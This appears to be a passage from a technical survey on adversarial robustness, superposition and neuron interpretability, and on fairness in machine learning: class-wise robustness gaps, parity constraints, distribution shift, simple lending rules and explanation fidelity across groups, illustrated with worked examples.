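The ResNet results of the two studies may not conflict. Gorton and Lewis used ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and is far more demanding for a ResNet-18 than CIFAR-10, which has ten. Bereska and colleagues would also expect adversarial training on such a task to reduce the number of features.

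The two studies also don't measure the same quantity. F depends on how much each feature is used, not on the angles between features, which determine the interference. Four equally active features give F = 4 whether they are perpendicular or crowded into a plane. A wide network with only two classes to distinguish may have unused dimensions, in which case it could double its features without adding interference. In principle, a ratio of F to neurons above 1 would mean that some interference is unavoidable, but Bereska and colleagues recommend using their counts for comparisons rather than as literal numbers of features.

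Their results are therefore evidence against the claim that adversarial training works by reducing the number of features. They are much weaker evidence on whether interference makes networks fragile, because adversarial training could leave the interference in place and still protect the network, for instance by making each feature less sensitive to small changes in the pixels.

### Attacks that follow the overlaps

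Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, measured the angles directly in a network's last layer, where each class has a direction that can be read from the weights. In their synthetic task, the network receives some evidence for each class and must pick the class with the most. A narrow layer in the middle forces the classes to share dimensions.

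For example, suppose four classes share two dimensions, with classes 1 and 3 pointing in opposite directions and classes 2 and 4 likewise. If x1 is the evidence for class 1, and so on, the network scores class 1 as x1 − x3 and class 2 as x2 − x4. With evidence of 1 for class 1, 0.8 for class 2 and none for the others, it correctly answers class 1. If an attacker adds 0.3 to the evidence for class 3, the score of class 1 drops to 0.7 and the network answers class 2. This is a true adversarial example because class 1 still has the most evidence, and the attacker changed only the evidence for class 3, which was neither the correct class nor the one the network chose.

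For these networks, the most effective small change to the input can be calculated from the weights. To move an input from class j to class k, it is proportional to

W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

where W_e maps the input to the narrow layer and w_j and w_k are the directions of the two classes. The changes that projected gradient descent found were nearly parallel to this prediction, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would mean exactly parallel). When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the networks kept the classes perpendicular and 1,000 attempted attacks all failed.

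The overlaps also explained when an attack on one network would fool another. When the evidence for different classes was uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations in the data made every network arrange the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer near the end of image transformers. An attack that turned a lorry into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", as predicted from the overlaps. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and actual side effects on other classes was 0.89 when the ten classes shared two dimensions and 0.16 when they had ten dimensions. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, had a similar effect without the narrow layer. It reduced the number of dimensions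 that an ordinary transformer effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

The synthetic networks are good evidence that interference alone can create adversarial examples. The correlations in image transformers are weaker evidence, because they describe where a successful attack pushes the network rather than how easily it succeeds. An attack also has few other directions to take in two dimensions. Stevinson and colleagues do not claim that superposition is necessary for fragility, and they expect it to matter most in networks that are short of capacity.

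### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of the three studies changed interference in a real network while holding everything else fixed. Gorton and Lewis had no way to do this, and Bereska and colleagues list it as future work, suggesting architectures that discourage superposition.

One version would be to train two image classifiers of the same size on the same data, without adversarial training, and penalise one of them for overlap between its feature directions. If interference is a major cause of fragility, the penalised classifier should resist strong attacks better at the same accuracy on clean images. Measuring F in both would show whether robustness depends on the number of features or on how they overlap. The last layer is the easiest place to start because its class directions are known. In earlier layers, the penalty would have to rely on a sparse autoencoder's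 estimates of the feature directions.

Even a positive result would establish only half of the claim that superposition causes both opacity and fragility. The classifier with less overlap would also have to be easier to understand, which neither reconstruction error nor F measures.

### Neurons that are cleaner than expected

The other half of the claim rests largely on polysemantic neurons, which respond to seemingly unrelated things. The best-known example, in the early image classifier InceptionV1, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata, who helped find the circuit that introduced the idea of superposition, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that it was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. When he retrained the network with newer architectural improvements but the same size and data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer were easy to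 interpret, compared with almost none before. In smaller versions, neurons covered broader concepts rather than mixing unrelated ones. For example, a single neuron responded to many kinds of car.

Cammarata also examined the language model Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that roughly 90% of these have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He warns that these preliminary figures depend on what counts as one concept rather than two.

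Two other papers suggest the same conclusion. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computations as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two seemingly unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool and a question about the Gospels, but adds the name "John" in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. Facts were still spread over many neurons, but mostly over neurons for related concepts.

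A large model can still be hard to understand as a whole when its individual neurons are readable. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in one language model, and its loss rose by only 2.9%. (Owen Lewis co-wrote both this paper and the 2025 paper with Gorton.) In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed to stay within the same limit on loss. Larger models needed more neurons for each token (a word or part of one), though a smaller share of their total. Within the Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

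### What clean neurons mean for the shared-cause claim

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes mixed neurons from superposition. Two features in two dimensions can point along (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Both neurons then respond to both features, but the features don't interfere because their directions are perpendicular. The difference also appeared in training. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reduced the number of effective features by up to half, even though it is known to make neurons more mixed.

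Clean neurons can also coexist with superposition elsewhere in the network. In a transformer, the neurons read from and write to the residual stream, a list of numbers that carries information from layer to layer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because interference everywhere would create too much noise. Stevinson and colleagues note that Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens using a stream of 4,096 dimensions, so the tokens have to share dimensions. The neuron findings therefore don't rule out that interference makes networks fragile.

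They weaken the idea that the same interference makes individual neurons hard to read, but a shared cause might still exist in the connections between neurons. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, explain that even perfectly clean features would have to interact through the narrow residual stream, so two features that never occur together can appear strongly connected. This misleads anyone trying to work out the algorithm from the weights. An attacker who made the two features occur together might be able to exploit the same connection.

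Both sides also assume that a network represents concepts as directions that add up, which may not hold well enough for the calculation. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained pairs of vectors to add to a language model's activations. Each vector on its own steered the model towards one task, but adding both steered it towards a completely unrelated task. Where a network responds like this, adding up overlaps will not predict an attack's effect.

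Cammarata's retrained versions of InceptionV1 offer a direct test of whether mixed neurons and fragility have the same cause. They have the same size and training data as the original but far more readable neurons, so if the cause is shared, they should be harder to fool with adversarial attacks.

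## How robust training changes fairness, and fairness constraints change robustness

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images, far more for some classes than for others. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained the same kind of network on CIFAR-10 with and without attacks. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so the differences don't come from a shortage of examples.

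| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Error under attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Car | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

Under attack, the ordinary network misclassified every picture of a car or a cat. Adversarial training protected about two thirds of the cars but only 17% of the cats, and it also reduced accuracy on unattacked pictures much more for cats. A traffic-sign recogniser with this pattern could have good average accuracy and still be unreliable on a few signs.

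### Why the harder class loses more

Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with two classes, one more spread out than the other. Suppose the classes are equally common and a classifier receives a single number for each object. Class A's numbers follow a bell curve with mean −2 and standard deviation 1, and class B's follow one with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The classifier answers "B" whenever the number exceeds a threshold. The most accurate threshold is −0.34, where the two curves cross. It misclassifies 4.8% of A and 12.1% of B, so B is the harder class.

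If an attacker can move every value by up to 0.5, the worst attack moves A's values up and B's down. Training a model against this attack is in effect training it on bell curves centred at −1.5 and 1.5. These cross at −0.08, so the new threshold is closer to B than the old one. Because A's values lie closer together, the attack would push another 7.5% of A across the old threshold but only another 5.8% of B. Moving the threshold towards B therefore reduces the model's total error, because A's error falls by more than B's rises.

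On clean data, the new threshold misclassifies 2.8% of A and 14.9% of B. The average error rises only from 8.5% to 8.8%, but the gap between the classes grows from 7.3 to 12.1 percentage points. Robust models therefore have wider gaps not only because they are less accurate overall.

The CIFAR-10 results are less clear on this point. In the example, the easier class gains from robust training, but in the real network errors rose for all four classes in the table and roughly tripled for both cats and cars. A general loss of accuracy that tripled every error rate would also widen the gap between cats and cars by about 19 points, almost all of the increase Xu and colleagues observed.

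*DAFA* (2024) proves, for a similar pair of bell curves, that the gap in errors is also larger when the classes are closer together, with or without an attack. If A and B were centred on −4 and 4 instead, the gap would be only 0.3 points for the most accurate threshold and 0.5 for the most robust one.

### Comparing certified robustness by class

Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, looked for the same pattern without using attacks. They gave each image x with correct class y the score

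g(x) = √(π/2) · max(p_y − p_other, 0)

where p_y is the model's output for the correct class, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and p_other is its highest output for any other class. The score is a certified lower bound on the Euclidean length of a change that alters the prediction. Averaging it within each class shows which classes a model protects least.

They applied this to 17 robust CIFAR-10 models and five ImageNet models. Cats were the least robust class in 13 of the CIFAR-10 models and dogs in the other four, although the models were trained with many different methods. This suggests that much of the pattern comes from the data, particularly the resemblance between cats and dogs. Two of the ImageNet models had at least one class with a score of zero.

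Shah and colleagues also found that models with higher average scores had a wider range between their best and worst classes, and they interpret this as a tension between robustness and fairness. Their results are more favourable than this suggests. On CIFAR-10, the worst class scored 0.218 in the model with the widest range (0.43), but only 0.047 in the model with the narrowest range (0.11). The model with the widest range also had lower relative inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, and on ImageNet this inequality fell steadily as accuracy under attack rose.

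The score also depends on how confident a model is, which makes comparisons between models doubtful. Dividing a network's raw outputs by a constant changes the score but leaves every prediction the same. The two CIFAR-10 models just mentioned have almost the same accuracy under attack, 72.9% and 73.7%, but their average scores are 0.488 and 0.105. Part of the difference in range may therefore come from a difference in confidence.

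### Training that helps the worst class

Xu and colleagues reduced the gaps between classes with a method called Fair Robust Learning. It splits each class's error under attack into clean error and boundary error, the share of examples that the model classifies correctly until someone attacks them. During training, the method regularly measures both errors on separate images. If a class's clean error exceeds the average by more than a chosen tolerance, the method gives that class more weight. If its boundary error does, the method trains that class against larger attacks.

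Increasing the weight on boundary errors for deer reduced those errors but raised the clean error. Using larger attacks in training lowered the boundary error without raising the clean error. The table shows the results of combining the two methods with a tolerance of five percentage points. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Data | Training | Clean error, average | Clean error, worst class | Error under attack, average | Error under attack, worst class |
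|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 15.5% | 33.8% | 56.4% | 82.7% |
| | Fair Robust Learning | 17.0% | 26.8% | 52.7% | 69.5% |
| SVHN | Adversarial | 9.4% | 19.8% | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| | Fair Robust Learning | 7.7% | 12.8% | 43.9% | 64.0% |

On SVHN, all four measures improved. On CIFAR-10, only average clean accuracy got worse, by 1.5 points. Standard adversarial training had therefore left room to improve fairness and robustness together, though the two may still conflict once that room is used up. The evaluation used projected gradient descent attacks, so stronger attacks might shrink these gains.

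### From classes to protected groups

Classes are the answers a model can give, while protected groups are the groups of people it gives answers about. A difference in error rates between cats and cars is therefore not discrimination. If a network estimates people's ages from photographs, the age brackets are its classes, and race and gender define protected groups. A method that equalises errors across age brackets may still leave a difference between races.

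Protected groups can also differ in robustness even when their error rates are equal. Suppose the bank approves half of each group, but the approved applicants in group A clear the threshold easily while those in group B only just pass. A small mistake in the records would then lead the bank to reject far more people in group B. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues call this robustness bias in *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020). For every distance τ, they measured the share of each group's members who are classified correctly and lie farther than τ from the decision boundary.

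For logistic regression, the distance to the decision boundary can be calculated exactly. For deep networks, the length of a successful attack gives an upper limit and randomised smoothing gives a lower limit. Both methods were checked on the logistic regression models, using 151 groups defined by class, race or gender. The attacks agreed with the exact calculation about whether a group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 cases, and smoothing agreed in 101.

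Nanda and colleagues tested several networks on UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled by age, gender and race. All the networks were less robust on faces labelled Black and on people aged 40 to 60, and more robust on faces labelled Asian and on children under 15. For other groups, the result depended on the network, so both the data and the model contribute to these differences. Adversarial training did not cause them, because the networks had ordinary training. Adding a penalty on the gap in robustness between groups reduced that gap.

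### Fairness constraints that move the boundary

Requiring equal error rates can make a model less robust. Tran, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, studied two bell curves like those above and required the same error rate for both. In the example, this moves the threshold to −0.67, in the opposite direction from robust training.

| Threshold | Clean error, A | Clean error, B | Average clean error | Average error under attack |
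|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal errors (−0.67) | 9.1% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 17.1% |
| Most accurate (−0.34) | 4.8% | 12.1% | 8.5% | 15.1% |
| Most robust (−0.08) | 2.8% | 14.9% | 8.8% | 14.6% |

To reduce group B's errors, the threshold has to move into a region where group A has many members, and an attacker can push those members across it. Under attack, the equal-error threshold no longer keeps the errors equal, and it misclassifies 20.2% of group A and 13.9% of group B.

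Tran and colleagues proved that the three thresholds come in this order for a range of spreads and attack sizes. They also proved that the equal-error threshold has the smallest average distance to the data of any threshold between the two means. When the classes are equally large, their errors are equal exactly when half of all the data lies on each side of the threshold. The equal-error threshold is therefore the median, and no other point has a smaller average distance to the data.

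Average distance is a poor measure of vulnerability, though. It differs by less than 2% across the three thresholds in the table. The number of points within the attacker's reach is a better measure. The conflict also depends on A and B having different standard deviations. If these were equal, all three thresholds would coincide.

Tran and colleagues then trained deep networks with a penalty for differences between the groups' losses. When the networks predicted ethnicity from UTKFace photographs, boundary errors were up to 9% larger with the penalty than without it. A stronger penalty also reduced the estimated distance from the boundary. This estimate is the gap between the probabilities of the two most probable classes, so the reduction may partly reflect lower confidence rather than a change in distance. The boundary errors are better evidence because they come from actual attacks.

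The theory assumes that a person's protected group is identical to the label being predicted, and the CIFAR-10 experiments also treat classes as groups. In a bank's case, however, both groups contain people who would repay and people who would default. The results show that equalising errors can reduce robustness, but not that every fairness constraint does.

The conflict also depends on the loss function. Standard losses keep growing as a misclassified point gets farther from the boundary, so a few distant members of B can pull the boundary towards A. Tran and colleagues replaced them with the ramp loss,

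min(1, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)))

where y is +1 or −1 and f(x) is the model's score. No single point can then contribute more than 1. Fair models trained with this loss made fewer errors under attack than those trained with unbounded losses.

### Robust training with a limit on the parity gap

Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, studied both directions with real protected groups. They used Adult Income, a dataset of 45,222 people from an American census, to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained logistic regression and a small network with 64 ReLUs, three times each with different random splits of the data. They compared results for men and women, but did not give the models a person's sex as an input.

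The attacks could change six numerical fields, such as age and weekly working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. The parity gap is the men's rate of positive predictions minus the women's, in percentage points. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual high earners whom the model identifies, and the table's last column gives the gap in this rate, which is the gap in equal opportunity. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on high earners and the accuracy on everyone else.

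| Model | Training | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, attacked | Parity gap, clean | Parity gap, attacked | TPR gap, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Ordinary | 76.5% | 64.1% | 19.0 | 23.9 | +12.2 |
| | Adversarial | 74.0% | 71.9% | 18.5 | 19.2 | +17.3 |
| | Adversarial with parity budget | 69.1% | 67.3% | 9.1 | 9.2 | −3.0 |
| Network | Ordinary | 78.3% | 62.8% | 18.6 | 24.2 | +8.0 |
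| | Adversarial | 77.5% | 74.2% | 18.3 | 18.9 | +8.7 |
| | Adversarial with parity budget | 74.3% | 71.1% | 10.0 | 9.6 | −8.7 |

The attack was designed only to cause errors, but it also widened the parity gap of the ordinary models by about five points. It affected men, who received more positive predictions, more than women. In the ordinary logistic model, it reversed 18.9% of the correct predictions about men and 6.3% of those about women. Adversarial training removed 85.7% of the increase in the parity gap for logistic regression and 89.5% for the network, but it left the gap on clean data almost unchanged, at a little over 18 points.

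By another measure, adversarial training made the logistic model less fair. Its true positive rate on clean data fell from 61.6% to 57.6% for men and from 49.4% to 40.2% for women, which widened the gap by five points. Rivas and Frank cite an earlier study of this dataset by Sooksatra and Rivas, which also found that adversarial training could worsen a fairness measure based on equalized odds.

To reduce the parity gap itself, Rivas and Frank added a budget τ to the training:

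(average predicted probability for men − average for women)² ≤ τ

The program checks this on attacked training examples after each pass through the data. If the model exceeds the budget, the penalty for the gap increases in the next pass. The results in the table use τ = 0.015, which allows a difference of about 12 percentage points between the average probabilities. The budget does not directly limit the gap in final predictions, because those depend on whose probabilities cross the 50% threshold.

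With this budget, the parity gap under attack was about half as large as with adversarial training alone. Balanced accuracy under attack fell by 4.59 points for logistic regression and 3.11 for the network, but both models still did better under attack than the ordinary ones. Balanced accuracy on clean data fell by about the same amount, so the budget made the models less accurate but not more fragile. Attacks reversed a slightly smaller share of their correct predictions than without the budget. The boundary effect that Tran and colleagues describe therefore doesn't appear here.

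Tighter budgets reduce accuracy more. At τ = 0.005, the logistic model's parity gap under attack was only 0.3 points, but its balanced accuracy was 59.0%, lower than the ordinary model's and not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Why the true positive rates reversed

Halving the parity gap also reversed the TPR gap. After adversarial training alone, the logistic model identified 57.6% of high-earning men and 40.2% of high-earning women. With the budget, it identified 41.8% of the men and 44.8% of the women. The parity gap narrowed mostly because men's positive prediction rate fell from 24.9% to 16.5%, while women's rose only from 6.4% to 7.3%. Philosophers call it levelling down when a gap narrows mainly because one group becomes worse off.

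An identity that Rivas and Frank derive explains the reversal. In each group, the rate of positive predictions is p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR, where p is the base rate and FPR the false positive rate. Subtracting the women's rate (subscript 1) from the men's (subscript 0) and rearranging gives

parity gap = p₀·(TPR₀ − TPR₁) + (1 − p₀)·(FPR₀ − FPR₁) + (p₀ − p₁)·(TPR₁ − FPR₁)

The last term comes from the difference in base rates, and it remains even if the error rates are equal. The published rates for the logistic model imply that about 31% of the men and 11% of the women are high earners. Its parity gap on clean data then divides up roughly as follows, in percentage points:

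| Training | From TPR | From FPR | From base rates | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 5.4 | 5.4 | 7.6 | 18.5 |
| Adversarial with parity budget | −0.9 | 1.6 | 8.4 | 9.1 |

The budget did not reduce the base-rate term, so the whole reduction in the gap had to come from the other two terms. A model that is better than guessing would have to make at least one of those two terms negative to bring the gap to zero, which means favouring women in TPR, FPR or both. Demanding parity between groups with different base rates therefore causes the reversal, even without robust training.

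Rivas and Frank also prove that a classifier can satisfy demographic parity exactly and still have a true positive rate gap of any size, which strengthens Hardt and colleagues' objection to demographic parity.

The study covers only one dataset and one protected attribute, and with three runs per setting the size of the reversal is uncertain. Under attack at τ = 0.015, one of the three logistic models still favoured men. The evaluation attack took ten steps from one starting point, so a stronger attack might do more damage. Some attacked records are also impossible, because the attack can change a person's years of education without changing their highest qualification. Rivas and Frank did not train models with the parity budget but without attacks, so their results don't show whether robust training makes parity harder or easier to achieve.

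### Fairness in a different population

The bank also needs its model to stay fair when the applicants change, but a fairness score may be unreliable even before that happens. In an experiment reported in *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), researchers drew 1,000 records from HELOC, a home-equity credit dataset, trained a classifier and measured its unfairness. They repeated this 10,000 times, and the measurements varied widely between samples. They also calculated a more cautious estimate, the worst unfairness under any distribution within a small earth mover's distance of the sample, which usually exceeded the true value.

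Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, examine base rates that change at different speeds in different groups. They assume that within each group, the features of people who would repay a loan keep the same distribution, as do the features of people who would default, and only the proportions of the two change. The model's true positive and false positive rates in each group then stay the same, so a model that satisfied equalized odds or equal opportunity before the shift still does in the new population.

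Demographic parity generally doesn't. Suppose the bank's model has a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups, and half of each group would repay. It approves 50% of both groups. In a recession, the share who would repay falls to 30% in group B but stays at 50% in group A. The bank now approves

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 38%

of group B, which creates a gap of 12 points although the model is the same. Predictive parity fails too, because only 63% of the approved applicants in group B would repay, compared with 80% in group A.

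Asiaee and Aryan proved that a threshold classifier can satisfy demographic parity both before and after such a change only if the classifier is no better than guessing or the changes in base rates cancel out. In the example, they cancel out only if both groups' base rates move by the same number of percentage points.

Their remedy works before the bank knows who repays. Since TPR and FPR carry over, the bank can calculate the new base rate, p, from its approval rate. If it approves 38% of group B, then 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.38, which gives p = 0.3. The bank can then correct its predicted probabilities and choose new thresholds that restore parity. But if the recession also makes missed payments common among people who would eventually repay, the assumption that TPR and FPR carry over fails. The estimate of p will then be wrong, and equalized odds may not hold either.

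Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, propose defining fairness itself as a kind of stability. A model is fair, on their definition, if its predictions change little when the population changes in specified ways. Individual fairness fits this definition if the change moves each person a short distance. For demographic parity, the change is in the mix of groups. If a model approves a share r₀ of group 0 and r₁ of group 1, and group 1 makes up a share π of the population, the overall approval rate is

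r₀ + π·(r₁ − r₀)

If two groups have approval rates of 80% and 40%, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as π goes from 0 to 1. The largest possible change is 40 points, which equals the parity gap. Equal opportunity works the same way if only the group mix among qualified people changes.

Requiring a model to behave stably as the group mix changes restates the familiar group fairness criteria. Taturyan and colleagues add a target for the overall approval rate. They train 30 models on versions of the data with different group mixes, then combine them so that the approval rate stays close to the target whatever the mix. An ordinary parity constraint limits only how fast the rate changes with the mix, so the rate may be stable but far from the target.

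On Adult Income and COMPAS, their method stayed closest to the target in every setting, but when they required demographic parity on Adult Income, it lost more accuracy than other methods at the strictest levels. They also trained models on California census data and tested them in 11 other states with different racial compositions. Their method again stayed closest to the target, although its rate still varied somewhat with the share of white residents, since the states differ in more than their racial mix.

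The guarantee covers changes in the mix of groups, provided the people within each group stay the same. It would not have helped the bank in the recession, when the mix could stay constant while group B's approval rate fell from 50% to 38%.

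## Whether simple models and explanations serve all groups equally

The bank can make its lending rule explainable by using fewer features. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018) that when one group is disadvantaged, for any rule simplified this way, some more complex rule is both more accurate and fairer to that group. Explanations of a complex model also simplify it, and they can be more accurate for one group than for another.

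### Lending on one feature instead of two

Suppose 2,000 people apply for loans, half from an advantaged group A and half from a disadvantaged group D. Their chance of repaying depends on their income and payment record, but not on their group.

| Steady income | Clean record | Chance of repaying | Applicants in A | Applicants in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 90% | 400 | 100 |
| Yes | No | 60% | 300 | 200 |
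| No | Yes | 50% | 200 | 300 |
| No | No | 20% | 100 | 400 |

The bank ignores payment records to keep its rule simple. The 1,000 applicants with a steady income all get a score of 75%, their average chance of repaying, and the other 1,000 get 35%. If the bank can make only 400 loans, it has to pick at random among the people who score 75%. The table compares this rule with three others.

| How the bank picks 400 borrowers | Expected to repay | From group D |
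|---|---|---|
| Steady income only | 300 | 120 |
| The same, but people in D with clean records go first | 310 | 167 |
| Steady income and group | 309 | 0 |
| Steady income and clean record | 360 | 80 |

The second rule is better than the first for both the bank and group D. It starts with the 100 people in D who have a steady income and a clean record. The simple rule ignored those records.

Under the third rule, simplifying creates an incentive to discriminate. Among people with a steady income, 77% of group A would repay, compared with 70% of group D, because clean records are less common in D. A bank that cares only about repayment and cannot see the records will therefore lend to group A first. If it can see the records, also knowing an applicant's group does not help it predict repayment.

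But adding the missing feature doesn't by itself help group D. The fourth rule leads to the most repayments but to fewer loans for group D than the simple rule, since most people with both advantages are in group A. The second rule avoids this only by explicitly favouring group D, which the law may forbid.

### What the theorem assumes

Kleinberg and Mullainathan write f(x) for how well qualified a person with features x is, whatever their group. They assume that the better qualified a type of person is, the more that type is concentrated in group A. If μ(x, A) is the share of all applicants who have features x and belong to A, then

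μ(x, A)/μ(x, D) > μ(x′, A)/μ(x′, D) whenever f(x) > f(x′)

In the example, this ratio rises from 0.25 for the least qualified type to 4 for the most qualified. A simple rule sorts people into cells by fixing some features and ignoring the rest, then gives everyone in a cell the cell's average f as their score. Decision trees work this way, with each leaf as a cell. A technical condition also rules out coincidental ties between averages.

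Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that any simple rule that puts people with different qualifications in the same cell can be improved on. Some other rule does at least as well on both the average qualification of the people selected and group D's share of them, however many people are selected, and it does strictly better on both for at least one number of people selected. They also proved that if a rule ignores group and puts unlike people in the same cell, splitting its cells by group raises the average qualification but lowers D's share.

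The first result is easy to prove when a cell contains both groups, because the cell's best-qualified members then include people from D, whom a better rule can select earlier. The proof is harder when the rule's cells already separate the groups. In that case, the assumption about disadvantage guarantees that someone in A scores higher than a person in D with identical features, and reducing that difference improves the rule.

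Group membership can be more useful to a selector than any single qualification. Suppose people are qualified if they have at least two of three features, and each feature is present in 90% of group A and 10% of group D. If an employer selects half the applicants using one feature, 91% of those selected are qualified, compared with 97% if the employer selects everyone in group A instead. Real employers may respond to such incentives. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment by Agan and Starr, who found that racial gaps in callbacks widened after local rules stopped employers from asking about criminal records.

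The assumption about disadvantage requires more than a difference in averages. In a counterexample from the same paper, group A has a slightly higher average qualification than group D (0.182 against 0.174), but the best-qualified type is more common in D. Among people with the more important feature, D averages 0.825 and A averages 0.72. Among people without it, D's average is also slightly higher. In this case, splitting the cells by group favours D and raises the average qualification of the people selected.

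The theorem also assumes that f is known. A real bank has to estimate it, and finer cells contain fewer past borrowers, so a detailed rule may be less accurate than it would be with unlimited data. If the records misstate who was creditworthy in group D, a more detailed rule could reproduce the error. Many credit scorecards use linear scores, which don't sort people into cells, and Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to such scores.

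### Visible rules and fair trees

The usual argument for simple models, and the basis of Rudin's case for readable ones, is that people can check them. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, also argue that such models help people find and correct biases. Anyone who reads the third lending rule can see that it puts group A first. A network with hundreds of inputs could do the same using inputs that stand in for group membership, and nobody might notice. This is consistent with the theorem, which compares rules only by whom they select and leaves out the chance that somebody will find and fix a bad one.

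Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, measured how much accuracy a fair model loses when it must also be readable. They used mixed-integer optimisation to search all trees up to a given depth, whereas the usual programs build a tree one question at a time. The search picks the tree that is most accurate on the training data while keeping the disparity between groups within a limit. The user chooses the fairness criterion, such as demographic parity or equalized odds.

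To compare trees with other models, they counted the parameters needed for one prediction and called this number decision complexity. A tree with three questions and four leaves has a complexity of 7, and a forest of 100 such trees has 700. A neural network with 20 inputs, layers of 50, 100 and 200 units, and one output has a complexity of about 26,000.

At the same limit on disparity, the best complex models were on average 4.2 percentage points more accurate on new data than the optimal trees. This gap is the accuracy lost by using a simple model at a given level of fairness, not the accuracy lost by making a model fairer. However, the tree method consistently found decisions with almost full parity, which the other methods rarely did. This may be due as much to the exact search, which enforces the limit directly, as to the simplicity of the trees.

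### Measuring the fidelity gap

A bank that keeps a complex model can explain it afterwards with a simpler one. Fidelity is how well the simpler model imitates the complex one, measured, for example, by the share of people for whom both make the same prediction. A fidelity gap is a difference in fidelity between groups.

*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured these gaps on four datasets. The methods tested included LIME, which fits a separate formula around each person, and small decision trees that imitate the whole model. The table gives the average difference in fidelity between groups, in percentage points.

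| Prediction | Groups | LIME, logistic regression | LIME, neural network | Tree, logistic regression | Tree, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 (Adult Income) | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 1.5 | 12.2 | 2.8 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.3 | 2.4 | 0.1 | 2.3 |

LIME had larger fidelity gaps on neural networks than on logistic regression in every dataset, presumably because its linear formulas can approximate logistic regression more closely. On the bar exam data, its fidelity to the neural network for the worst-served racial group was 21.4 points below the overall average.

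SHAP had no gap between groups when it used every feature, because its scores then add up exactly to the model's output. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues limited it to fewer features, and LIME's gaps also grew as its explanations got shorter. Shorter explanations are easier to read, so simplicity can again disadvantage some groups more than others.

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, tested fidelity differently. They added small random changes to all but the five features that an explanation ranked highest. A large change in the model's output meant that the explanation had missed something important. They compared men and women in data on German borrowers and on students, and racial groups in the COMPAS data. They tested six attribution methods on two types of model in each dataset, which made 36 comparisons. Eleven showed a statistically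 significant gap between groups, and seven of those involved neural networks. Across this and another test of fidelity, SHAP had significant gaps more often than any other method, so its perfect score on the imitation test is weak evidence that its top features are the right ones.

Dai and colleagues also compared the stability, repeatability and length of explanations between groups. Of their 162 comparisons, 30 were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about eight. But each test compared only five random splits of the same dataset, so the results don't show that the gaps would recur in a different population. A gap also isn't necessarily a fault, because if a model uses more features for one group, a faithful explanation for that group has to be longer.

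### Why the gaps arise

A simple explanation of a whole model can fit the majority better because the majority counts for more in the average. Suppose a model approves anyone who has either a salary or an established business, and nobody has both:

| | Group A | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Has a salary | 600 | 20 |
| Has a business | 50 | 40 |
| Has neither | 250 | 40 |

If the explanation can use only one feature, "approved if salaried" is the best choice, with 91% fidelity overall. But its fidelity is 94% for group A and only 60% for group D. "Approved if they own a business" would have 80% fidelity for D but only 33% for A.

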